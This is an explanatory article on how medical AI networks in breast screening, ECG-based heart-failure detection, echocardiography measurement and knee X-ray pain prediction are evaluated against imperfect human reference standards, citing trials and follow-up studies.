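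An interval cancer shows that screening did not protect the woman, not necessarily that anyone misread her mammogram. The radiologist may have overlooked a visible tumour or thought it harmless. Dense tissue may have hidden the tumour, since both look white on a mammogram. Or the tumour may have grown so fast that nothing was visible at the time of screening. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports that, in a British group of 55,010 women, 27% of the interval cancers were in the densest category of breast, compared with 11% of the cancers found at screening.

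Researchers go back to the old mammograms to find out how many of the cancers were visible. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) did this for 46 Norwegian interval cancers. The women had been screened by tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and shows the breast in thin slices. Three radiologists, who knew where each cancer had later appeared, judged that 17% had been obvious at the screening. Another 22% showed subtle signs that would not necessarily have justified calling the woman back, and 20% showed something too vague to act on. For the remaining 41%, the radiologists saw nothing at the site that warranted a recall, and nearly all of those cancers were found more than a year after the screening.

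In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave three radiologists the mammograms of Swiss women who later had interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones. The radiologists did not know where any cancer had been, since knowing this makes faint signs easier to see. In the 119 interval cancer cases that the researchers could also run through a network, the radiologists would have sent 37 of the women (31%) for further tests and found no sufficient reason to do so for the rest. Even among those 37 cases, 15 were not simple oversights, because the original screening had led to further examinations, some including a biopsy, which had not found the cancer.

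### What the networks made of them

Subelack and colleagues' network gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 51% of the cancers that the radiologists judged potentially missed, and to 13.4% of those in which they saw no sufficient abnormality. The researchers take the second figure as a sign that the network can detect some cancers that radiologists cannot see. But they also report that 13.4% of women without breast cancer score 50 or more, so at that cut-off the network flagged the apparently invisible cancers no more often than it flags women without the disease.

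Moshina and colleagues checked whether their network had marked the right place. It gave the screening mammogram an intermediate or high score in 27 of the 46 cancer cases. Its main mark was on the site of the later cancer in 16 of these and elsewhere in 11. Someone looking only at the scores would count all 27 as correct warnings, though in 11 the network had apparently responded to something else. Only one of the 16 correct marks was on a cancer where the radiologists found nothing to warrant a recall. The evidence is mixed, though, because in an earlier study that the paper cites, a previous version of the software correctly marked 37 cancers of this kind among 120 interval cancers with the highest score.

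In a larger study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial network on about a million Norwegian screening examinations from 2004 to 2021. They compared its scores with the cancers diagnosed at screening and in the two years after.

| Examinations flagged | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of scores | 92.8% | 38.2% |
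| Top 3% | 81.5% | 19.0% |
| Top 1% | 63.5% | 8.1% |

The network flagged far fewer of the cancers that the radiologists had missed than of those they had found. Some of the interval cancers did not exist yet when the mammograms were taken, and many of the others were probably hard for any reader to spot, so the figure of 15 cancers in the worked example is probably too high.

The top 3% of scores covers about 30,500 examinations. Screening found cancer in 4,871 of them. Of the other 25,600 or so, 344 (1.3%) were followed by an interval cancer, about seven times the usual rate. In 226 of those 344, both radiologists had given the mammogram the lowest suspicion score.

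Using later illness as the reference standard tends to favour the radiologists. When they suspected cancer, the woman had further tests and, if necessary, a biopsy, so a correct suspicion was confirmed within weeks. When only the network flagged the mammogram, she had no further tests, and the alarm counted as correct only if the cancer caused symptoms within two years. If the next routine screening found the tumour instead, the detection counted as a success for that screening and the network's alarm counted as false. This may help to explain why MRI found cancer in 6.4% of the Swedish women scanned, though the two groups also differed in how the network scored them and in who took part.

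### Asking the radiologist to look again

A screening programme can use such alarms without deciding in advance whether the network or the radiologists are more often right. The software that Hovda and colleagues tested gives each mammogram two scores. The "normal triaging" score identifies mammograms that are very unlikely to show cancer, and the "safety net" score identifies a small number that look highly suspicious. Mammograms in between go to the radiologists without a classification from the network.

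Germany's PRAIM study used a safety net of this kind in routine screening. When a radiologist entered a verdict of "normal" for a mammogram that the network had rated highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologist could then change the verdict or keep it. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, so PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and the mammograms read with the software may have differed from the rest.

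If a safety net had automatically sent the top 1% of scores in the Norwegian data to the meeting where radiologists discuss doubtful cases, the share of examinations discussed would have risen from 8.8% to 9.2%. That is roughly 4,000 more discussions among a million examinations. They would have covered 96 women who later had interval cancers and whom neither radiologist had put forward, or about one in 40 of the extra discussions, close to the 3% in the worked example.

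Discussing the mammograms would not have led radiologists to detect all 96 cancers. The top 1% also included 51 interval cancers that at least one radiologist had already flagged for discussion. The hospital had called back 21 of those women, examined them and found no cancer. In the other 30 cases, the radiologists had discussed the mammogram and decided against further tests.

Prompting the radiologist to look again also settles only some disagreements. Further tests show whether the network was right if the radiologist accepts the warning. If the radiologist dismisses it, the woman gets no further tests, and a mistaken dismissal comes to light only if she falls ill or a later screening finds the tumour. The second look is not blinded either, because the radiologist has already given a verdict and knows that the network disagrees.

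### Comparing whole ways of working

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to one of two kinds of screening. It did not randomise the individual cases in which radiologists and the network disagreed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. For half of them, two radiologists read the mammograms in the usual way. For the other half, a commercial network scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The network also helped the radiologists in this group detect suspicious areas.

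| | With the network | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check that having one radiologist read most mammograms would not let more cancers through. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The new method's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the old one's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed. AusDoc's headline goes too far, because the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase and do not establish that the network prevented any interval cancers.

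The difference in sensitivity is better supported. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. From the published rates, screening must have found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the network and 5.0 without it. If the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 per 1,000 in both groups, the higher detection rate alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from fewer interval cancers.

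Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours at the start, but by the end the group screened with the network had about 1.2 more diagnoses per 1,000 women, counting both kinds of cancer. Women in the other group may still have similar tumours that a later screening will find. In that case the network led to earlier diagnosis, which could make treatment easier and more effective. Some of the additional tumours may instead be overdiagnosed, in which case the higher sensitivity partly reflects harm. Later screening rounds can help to tell these apart, because if the network mainly brings diagnoses forward, the usual-reading group should catch up in diagnoses at its next screenings.

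The group screened with the network had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were large or had grown into nearby structures (38 against 48). These counts are descriptive, and Gommers and colleagues do not present them as proof of a difference, but they are somewhat reassuring because they fit what we would expect if the network were finding dangerous tumours earlier.

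MASAI does not show who was right when a radiologist and the network disagreed. The radiologists saw the network's output before making the final decision, so in many cases there was no separate human opinion to compare with it. The network could have helped by sending the most suspicious mammograms to two readers, even if it never changed a radiologist's mind. The trial would still have given a good overall result if the radiologists had been right to overrule the network thousands of times and wrong a few dozen times.

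That may not matter much to a health service deciding whether to adopt the software, since the service needs to know what happens to women screened in each way. More such evidence is coming. The UK's National Health Service has begun recruiting for the EDITH trial and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A trial of this kind gives little guidance to a radiologist looking at one mammogram that the network has flagged. The chance that this alarm is right depends on how common cancer is among such women, how well both readers do on difficult cases, and what an earlier mammogram or an MRI scan shows.

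## Heart tests: false alarms followed for years and measurements judged blind

In breast screening, the network and the radiologists looked at the same mammogram. In heart medicine, a network may disagree with a doctor who has used a different and more direct test. Even then, the network may be right. When researchers followed patients for years, those whose alarms had been counted as false fell ill far more often than those the network had cleared.

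The networks in these studies estimate the ejection fraction, which is the share of its blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat. A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after it contracts has ejected 70 ml, or 58%. Doctors usually regard 50% or more as normal. Below 40%, most drugs for heart failure become an option, and at about 35% a doctor may consider an implanted defibrillator. Early treatment can slow the disease, but many people with a low ejection fraction feel well at first.

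Doctors usually measure the ejection fraction by ultrasound. In the standard method, described in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), a sonographer, or ultrasound specialist, traces the inner wall of the ventricle at its fullest and emptiest. Software treats each outline as a stack of discs and adds up their volumes. Guidelines recommend repeating this over several heartbeats, but busy clinics often trace one beat or estimate by eye.

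An electrocardiogram (ECG) is cheaper and quicker. Electrodes on the skin record the electrical signals that make the heart contract, but not how much blood it holds or how far its walls move. A weak ventricle often changes the trace, but *Use of artificial intelligence for detecting left ventricular dysfunction* notes that the same changes have other causes. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) cites an older scoring system, based on six visible ECG abnormalities, that detected only 44% of the people with a weak ventricle.

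### Alarms that ultrasound did not confirm

In 2019, researchers at the Mayo Clinic, a US medical centre, published a network that uses only the ECG to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or lower. They trained it on 44,959 patients who had received both an ECG and an ultrasound, and tested it on 52,870 others. Measured against ultrasound, its sensitivity was 86.3% and its specificity was 85.7%.

About 7.8% of the patients in that study had the condition. Among 1,000 such patients, the network would flag 67 of the 78 who have it and 132 of the 922 who don't. Ultrasound would confirm only about a third of those 199 alarms.

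Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, got similar results with a newer version designed to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or lower. They tested it on 13,960 patients from four other US health systems, and ultrasound confirmed 30.5% of its alarms. Their published counts also show how often it flagged patients with different ejection fractions.

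| Ejection fraction on ultrasound | Patients | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or lower | 545 | 92% |
| Above 30%, up to 40% | 551 | 77% |
| Above 40%, below 50% | 924 | 51% |
| 50% or higher | 11,940 | 14% |

The study counted an alarm as correct if the person's ejection fraction was 39% and as false if it was 41%, though hearts at these two levels are almost equally weak. About 22% of the false alarms were for people with ejection fractions between 40% and 50%. Ultrasound readings of the same heart often differ by more than five percentage points, so some of these alarms may have been correct. The other 78% were for people with a normal ejection fraction, and measurement error is unlikely to explain most of those.

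### What happened to the patients with false alarms

The Mayo Clinic researchers then looked at later records of patients whose ultrasound had not shown the condition. Patients the network had flagged went on to develop it at 4.1 times the rate of those it had cleared (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0).

This figure is a hazard ratio, the rate at which people still free of a condition develop it in one group divided by the same rate in another. Suppose that each year 1% of the cleared patients who are still well fall ill, compared with 4% of the flagged ones. The hazard ratio is about 4. After ten years, about 10% of the cleared patients and 34% of the flagged patients have fallen ill. The flagged group's share is about 3.5 times as high, but about two-thirds of that group is still well.

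Sangha, Nargesi and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction from Electrocardiographic Images*, studied a separate network that reads pictures of ECGs instead of the electrical data. They followed patients from Yale New Haven Hospital whose ejection fraction had been at least 40%. Over a median of 3.2 years, it fell below 40% in 264 of the 1,125 patients the network had flagged (23.5%) and 199 of the 2,921 it had cleared (6.8%). The hazard ratio was 3.9.

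If the flagged patients had fallen ill at the same rate as the others, they would have had about 77 cases instead of 264. The extra 187 cases represent about one in six of the flagged patients. So even if the network had detected early disease in all 187, about five in six of its false alarms had no such justification during the study.

An even smaller share of flagged patients developed the condition in Leipzig, where the follow-up was shorter. König, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, tested a third network on patients who had started with an ejection fraction of at least 50%. The hazard ratio was again about 4, but only 9% of those flagged developed the condition before their follow-up scan, typically about a year later.

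These studies could count only patients who had another ultrasound. Doctors usually order one because something worries them, so the scanned patients were probably sicker than the rest, and the true share of flagged patients who fall ill may be lower than 23.5%. At Yale, 46% of the patients with false alarms had a later scan, compared with 36% of those the network had cleared.

### Early disease or general risk

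A later diagnosis does not show that the earlier ultrasound was wrong, just as an interval cancer does not prove that anyone misread the mammogram. A heart can pump normally in March and fail after a heart attack in October. The network predicted that the ejection fraction was low on the day of the ECG, and for most of these patients it was not.

The network may still have picked up something real. Heart muscle can be diseased before it pumps less blood, and the disease may already affect the heart's electrical signals. Sangha and colleagues suggest that an ECG can show signs of disease before any weakness appears on ultrasound.

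A less impressive explanation is that the network recognises people likely to develop heart trouble of any kind. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* notes that ECGs predict age, sex and body mass index well. Older people develop weak hearts more often, so a network that only estimated age would also produce false alarms in people who later became ill.

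Sangha and colleagues tested part of this explanation. When they adjusted for age, sex and initial ejection fraction, the hazard ratio fell from 3.9 to 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.8), so age and sex cannot account for the whole effect. The drop is harder to interpret because 22.8% of the false alarms were in people whose ejection fraction was already between 40% and 50%. Adjusting for ejection fraction therefore removes some of the effect of early disease that the network may have detected, as well as some of the general risk. They did not adjust for diabetes, high blood pressure or other illnesses.

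*Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction* provides stronger evidence for general risk. It compared five networks built to detect different heart conditions, including a weak ventricle, a narrowed valve and a leaking valve. Across ECGs from 233,689 people, each network's score was linked to its own condition, but equally or more strongly to many other diseases of the heart and blood vessels. The scores also predicted many kinds of new heart disease. A network trained to recognise a patient's sex did not show this pattern, so the five networks were probably detecting something about the health of the heart and blood vessels that was not specific to the condition each was built to find.

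Several comparisons could separate the two explanations further:

- Match flagged and cleared patients on age, ejection fraction, blood pressure, diabetes and other illnesses. If the flagged patients still fall ill more often, known risk factors are not the whole story.
- Count other diagnoses too. If false alarms are followed by valve disease or strokes as often as by a weak ventricle, the network is measuring general risk.
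- Give both groups a more sensitive heart scan or blood test at the time of the alarm, and have someone who hasn't seen the network's answer read it. Early disease should show up more often in the flagged group.
- Repeat the ultrasound on a fixed schedule for everyone, so that doctors do not look harder for disease in one group.

*Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, a review of evidence up to May 2026, likewise calls for checks against imaging, blood markers and long-term outcomes. Without such checks, later illness is too easy a test for the network to pass, because a supporter can count every patient who falls ill as an early detection and say the rest have not fallen ill yet.

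### The same networks at other hospitals

The Mayo Clinic network did much worse in a general population. Attia and colleagues ran it on 4,277 adults from two Russian cities, only 26 of whom (0.6%) had an ejection fraction of 35% or lower. At the original cut-off, it found 7 of the 26 and raised 111 false alarms, so ultrasound confirmed only 5.9% of its alarms. At a much lower cut-off, it found 22 of the 26 (84.6%) but flagged 36% of everyone tested, and only 1.4% of the people it flagged had an ejection fraction that low.

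Low prevalence explains why so few alarms were correct, but not why the network ranked people less well. Its area under the curve fell from 0.93 to 0.82. The Russian participants were younger and healthier than Mayo Clinic patients, and the ECG equipment was different. With only 26 cases, the 0.82 estimate is imprecise.

The hospital that supplies the training data can also affect how well a network performs elsewhere. Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022), in *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis*, trained one network at each of four hospitals. The Boston and Tokyo networks both scored about 0.91 at their own hospitals. At the other hospitals, the Boston network scored between 0.905 and 0.915, while the Tokyo network dropped to between 0.849 and 0.877. Testing each network only at its own hospital would not have revealed this difference.

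Recent results are better overall but still uneven. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, published in September 2026, pooled five tests at outside hospitals and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. In *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, published the same month, one network detected only 46% of the weak hearts and another only 64%.

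Some studies also leave out ECGs that the software cannot read. Carter and colleagues excluded 2,040 of their 16,000 records for this reason, mostly because of the settings on the ECG machines. When they counted every excluded record as an error, sensitivity fell from 84.5% to 76.5% and specificity from 83.6% to 72.7%. That is a worst case, but a hospital with incompatible machines would get no answer at all. (Anumana, the company that sells the software, paid for the study, and the Mayo Clinic may profit from sales.)

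Croon, Boonstra and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram Models for Detection of Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (2026), tried to compare the published networks on the same patients, using heart MRI as the reference standard. They found 51 networks, all with good reported results, but only four research groups shared theirs for testing. The shared networks scored between 0.83 and 0.93.

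### Giving the alarms to doctors

Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic ran a randomised trial of the network in primary care, described in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). They assigned 120 care teams either to receive the network's results or to work as usual. The 22,641 patients had no known heart failure and were having an ECG anyway. When the network flagged a patient, the doctor received an email suggesting an ultrasound. The researchers counted any ejection fraction of 50% or lower as a diagnosis.

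| Within 90 days | Doctors saw the results | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| New diagnoses, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Ultrasound, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Ultrasound, flagged patients | 49.6% | 38.1% |

The network also scored the patients in usual care, without telling their doctors. For every 100 flagged patients, showing doctors the result led to about 11.5 more ultrasounds and 5 more diagnoses. The extra scans produced roughly one diagnosis for every 2.3, at least as good as the one for every 2.6 from scans that doctors ordered on their own (14.5 diagnoses from 38.1 scans). The doctors therefore learned something from these alarms that they had not already acted on.

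Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports an overall gain of five new diagnoses per 1,000 patients screened. Since the network flagged only 6% of patients, about three of those five came from flagged patients. The other two came from patients it had cleared, and may reflect chance or doctors who had become more alert to the condition. Half of the flagged patients whose doctors saw the alarm had no ultrasound, so nobody found out whether the network was right about them.

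Two more trials have since been reported, one testing alerts for hospital inpatients in Taiwan (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*) and one covering women in Nigeria during and after pregnancy. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined these with the earlier trial and found 36% more new diagnoses with the networks, or one extra for every 204 people screened.

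The doctors in these trials knew which patients the network had flagged, and may have looked harder for disease in them. In Nigeria, every woman in the network group had an ultrasound because the protocol required it, and this alone could raise the number of diagnoses. More diagnoses also don't necessarily mean better health. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, an August 2026 review, points out that neither the Mayo Clinic trial nor the Taiwanese one was designed to show a benefit to patients.

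### Ultrasound measurements judged blind

All of this assumes the ultrasound measurement is correct, but people make that measurement too. A blinded trial by He and colleagues tested whether a network could do the sonographer's part of the work. The cardiologists who checked each measurement did not know whether a sonographer or a network had made it.

The researchers used 3,495 ultrasound examinations recorded at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles in 2019. They randomly assigned 1,740 to the network and 1,755 to one of 25 sonographers for a first measurement. One of ten cardiologists then opened each full examination and could accept or adjust the tracing already on it. The main outcome was how often the cardiologist changed the ejection fraction by more than five percentage points.

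| Cardiologist's response | Network measured first | Sonographer measured first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average change | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Moved the value across the 35% line | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The difference in substantial corrections was 10.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.7 to 13.2. The trial's main aim was to show that the network was not appreciably worse, and its secondary aim was to test whether the network was better, which it was. But on poor-quality images the average correction was almost the same for both, and the researchers had already excluded 274 examinations because a sonographer could not trace the ventricle.

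To hide whether the network or a sonographer had made the first measurement, the researchers had the network trace only one heartbeat, as a busy sonographer would, although it could have measured every one. They also made it use one view of the heart or two about as often as the sonographers did. After each examination, the cardiologists guessed who had made the first measurement. They were right 32.3% of the time, wrong 24.2% of the time and unsure in the other 43.4%. A common index of blinding subtracts the share of wrong guesses from the share of right ones, so 0 means perfect blinding and 1 means everyone guessed correctly. The index was about 0.08 in each group, well inside the range that researchers consider good.

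The cardiologists made corrections of similar size whether they believed a measurement came from a network or a sonographer. They changed the network's measurements by 3.6 points on average when they believed a network had made them, and by 3.4 when they believed a sonographer had. They changed the sonographers' measurements by 3.8 and 4.0 points, respectively. They guessed the source after finishing, so a large correction may have influenced the guess.

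Under this design, either the network or the sonographers could have been judged less accurate. If the researchers had treated the sonographers' measurements as correct, every difference would have counted against the network, however good it was. If the cardiologists had known which measurements came from the network, those who distrusted software might have corrected them more, and those who admired it might have overlooked its mistakes. The reviewers of the disputed lung scans lacked this protection against their own expectations, as do doctors who grade medical advice knowing that a chatbot wrote it.

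Even a blinded cardiologist tends to stay close to the tracing they are shown, an effect called anchoring. The final values were about 3 or 4 points from the first measurement, but 6 or 7 points from what another cardiologist had reported when the patient was originally examined. Anchoring affected both groups, so it does not obviously favour the network, unless the network's mistakes looked more convincing than a sonographer's.

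The original reports provide a partial check, because the cardiologists who wrote them had not seen the trial's tracings. The final value differed from the original report by an average of 6.3 points when the network had measured first and 7.2 points when a sonographer had, so the network still had a modest advantage. Even with the network's help, half of the final values were more than five points from the original report.

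Neither comparison shows which measurement was closest to the heart's true ejection fraction. Determining that would take a more accurate test, such as MRI. The network was trained on 144,184 ultrasound videos from Stanford, presumably with clinicians' measurements as labels, so its measurements may have the same biases as those of the cardiologists who judged it. If cardiologists generally trace the ventricle slightly too large, they will make fewer corrections to a network that does the same than to a sonographer who traces it correctly.

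The same caution applies to a later result described in *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a 2026 review. Across 602 examinations and 23 kinds of heart measurement, a network differed less from each of three human readers than the readers differed from one another. A network that had learned to give the average of human readers' answers would do this even if that average were wrong. Its answer would lack the random error of an individual reader, so if the readers' errors are independent and similar in size, it would typically be about 30% closer to each reader than the readers are to one another.

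## Knee X-rays: when the experts' grading scale leaves something out

A radiologist can apply a grading scale correctly and still miss something that matters to the patient, because the scale leaves it out. Other radiologists who use the same scale will miss it too, so neither a vote nor a discussion among them will reveal the error. The usual scale for knee arthritis may have this kind of gap. Researchers found evidence of it when they trained a network on patients' reports of pain.

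### Pain that the grade does not explain

Osteoarthritis of the knee is a gradual breakdown of the joint and its cartilage. Radiologists grade it on X-rays with the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no signs) to 4 (severe). The grade depends on bony spurs, narrowing of the gap between the bones, and hardening of the bone under the cartilage. A grade of 2 or more usually counts as osteoarthritis. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) notes that a difference of one grade can move a patient from conservative treatment to steroid injections, or change whether they qualify for referral to a surgeon.

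The grade predicts pain poorly. Some people with grade 0 knees report severe pain, and some with grade 4 report none. Among patients in the United States with the same grade, Black patients report more pain than white patients, and people with lower incomes or less education report more pain than people with higher incomes or more education.

One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, makes the same damage hurt more. Another is that these patients have damage the scale does not count. Kellgren and Lawrence developed it in the 1950s among white British people, so it may miss causes of pain that are more common in other groups. The first explanation calls for treatment such as psychological support, and the second for treatment that acts on the knee, such as surgery or physiotherapy.

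### A network trained on patients' pain

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist, and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in 2021. They used X-rays from up to five visits for each of 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained and tuned a network on 2,877 of these people and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black.

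The network's main task was to predict the patient's own pain score for each knee from the X-ray alone. The score comes from a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, such as straightening the leg, and runs from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (none). During training, the network also predicted the radiologists' grade and 18 other features they had recorded, which steered it towards medically relevant parts of the image.

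The table compares the radiologists' grade with the network's predicted pain score, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Share accounted for | Radiologists' grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain among all patients | 10% (8–13%) | 16% (13–19%) |
| Pain gap between Black patients and others | 9% (3–16%) | 43% (33–56%) |
| Pain gap by income | 16% (5–29%) | 32% (18–50%) |
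| Pain gap by education | 8% (−1–18%) | 30% (18–44%) |

On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network score. The network's score accounted for about 4.5 of the 10.6 points, leaving more than half of the gap unexplained.

Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. Guessing the average for everyone would give a typical error of about 16 points, and the network reduces that only to about 15. The network can still explain much of the racial gap in pain because race accounts for only about 6% of the total variation. In principle, a score could explain the whole gap and still predict individuals badly.

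### Why the radiologists' grades could not reveal this

To compare the two measures directly, Pierson and colleagues sorted the network's scores into five categories, each the same size as the corresponding grade. The categories matched the grades for only 49% of knees. A study that used the grades as its reference standard would have counted the other 51% as errors by the network. Yet the network's categories explained 15% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. If a very painful knee has a grade of 1, a network that rates it as severe is closer to what the patient feels, but such a study would count that rating as an error.

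When the team trained the same kind of network to predict the grades instead, it matched them much better, explaining 87% of their variation. But even a perfect copy of the grades would explain only 10% of the variation in pain and 9% of the racial gap.

Random errors in training labels can cancel out, as they did with the handwritten digits, but an omission from the grading scale remains however many X-rays the radiologists grade, because the omitted feature never affects a label. Finding such a feature requires a different kind of label, such as patients' reports of pain. According to National Academies slides on the study, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with pain reports are much harder to find.

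The grade and the 18 other features together explained 73% of the variation in the network's scores. Adjusting for them did not weaken the link between those scores and pain, which suggests that the network had found something new rather than only weighing the familiar signs differently. However, radiologists had recorded most of the 18 features only for people who developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee, and the team set them to zero for everyone else. Some of what looks new may therefore be ordinary signs that the radiologists did not record.

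Later work supports the idea that X-rays contain traces of damage that the scale does not count. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,561 knees with a grade of 0 or 1 from the same US study. MRI showed cartilage damage of at least moderate severity in 31% of them. A network given only the X-rays could partly distinguish these knees from the others (area under the curve 0.73). The paper did not test whether this damage explained anyone's pain.

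### Is the pain in the knee?

Jure Leskovec, one of Pierson's co-authors, said in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is in the knee." The argument is that a network given only knee X-rays could not predict pain caused by something else. The philosophers Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that the team assumes the cause lies in the knee without giving a causal explanation. Pierson and her colleagues acknowledge in their paper that they could not tell which features the network used.

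As a reference standard, a patient's report is the best available measure of how much a knee hurts, but only an indirect measure of how damaged it is. A network trained on such reports will use anything in the X-ray that correlates with more pain, including signs of age or body weight. *Socioeconomic Status and the Experience of Pain* (Cutler, Meara and Stewart, 2020) found that physically demanding jobs and obesity each explained about a third of the difference in knee pain between education levels. Psychological traits explained little, which counts against stress as the main cause but does not show that the extra pain comes from damage a surgeon could repair.

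A network may also be able to detect a patient's race from a knee X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays of chests, hands, necks and other parts of the body, with areas under the curve of 0.91 to 0.99. The study did not test knees. If a network can recognise Black patients, and Black patients report more pain, it could predict more pain for them without detecting any damage.

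Pierson and colleagues ran several checks for this kind of problem:

- A one-point difference in the network's score went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. After they adjusted for race, income and education, the figure was still 0.83.
- Adjusting instead for age, sex, body mass index, hospital site, past knee injuries and other factors lowered it to 0.77.
- The network predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group, and within every weight category.
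- They retrained it on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five. On average it accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade.

These results show that the network was not merely recognising race or weight, but part of the 43% could still come from something other than the knee. If the network recognised Black patients and predicted 3 points more pain for each of them, whatever the state of their knees, it would still predict pain just as well within each racial group, so it could pass the checks. But a Black patient and a white patient with the same network score would no longer have equally bad knees, because 3 points of the Black patient's score would come from race. Those 3 points alone would shrink the unexplained gap by about 2.5 points (3 × 0.83), more than half of the 4.5 points that the network accounted for.

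Another of the team's experiments helps to limit the possibility that the network was recognising race. They trained a network on data with no Black patients, which could not have taught it that Black patients report more pain. It accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. Pierson and colleagues suggest that diverse data helped those networks learn signs of damage that matter more in Black patients, but recognising race would produce the same difference. The share of the gap that comes from the knee could therefore be closer to a fifth than to 43%, though still about twice what the grade captures.

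A network can recognise race without relying on it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes evidence that networks trained to diagnose disease from chest X-rays relied on race only slightly, if at all. This is only partly reassuring about a network trained on pain scores, because those scores differed by more than 10 points between the groups.

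The team also mapped the image regions that most affected the predictions, and the maps highlighted the joint, as they should. However, *Mask of Truth*, a study of eye photographs, found that a network may use the wrong feature within the correct region. Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the signs of race to any one part of the image, so maps that highlight the joint do not rule out that the network used those signs.

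For the 22% of observations that included an MRI scan, radiologists' MRI readings accounted for 2% of the racial gap, while the network's score accounted for 52%. Either the standard way of reading an MRI also leaves out something important, or much of what the network detected was not damage to the knee, and these results don't show which.

The patients' later outcomes give the knee explanation some support. Among people with the same pain at the start, those with worse network scores were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits. Among people with the same starting Kellgren–Lawrence grade, those with worse scores also had grades that worsened slightly more. The network may have detected some damage before it affected the grade, but it may also have identified people at higher general risk, as with the heart patients.

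### A second network on the same data

Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, also trained networks to predict pain from the Osteoarthritis Initiative's X-rays. Theirs explained 14% of the variation in pain, close to Pierson's 16%, from smaller images of one knee at a time.

The researchers then looked at knees where the grade and the pain did not match. Of the 3,668 test X-rays with grade 0, 710 came from people with substantial pain, and the network identified 56% of these. It did much worse on badly damaged knees that hurt little, identifying only 13 of 88. The 56% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the paper does not report how many painless grade 0 knees the network flagged. At the cut-off where the network's sensitivity and specificity were about equal, both were only around 60%.

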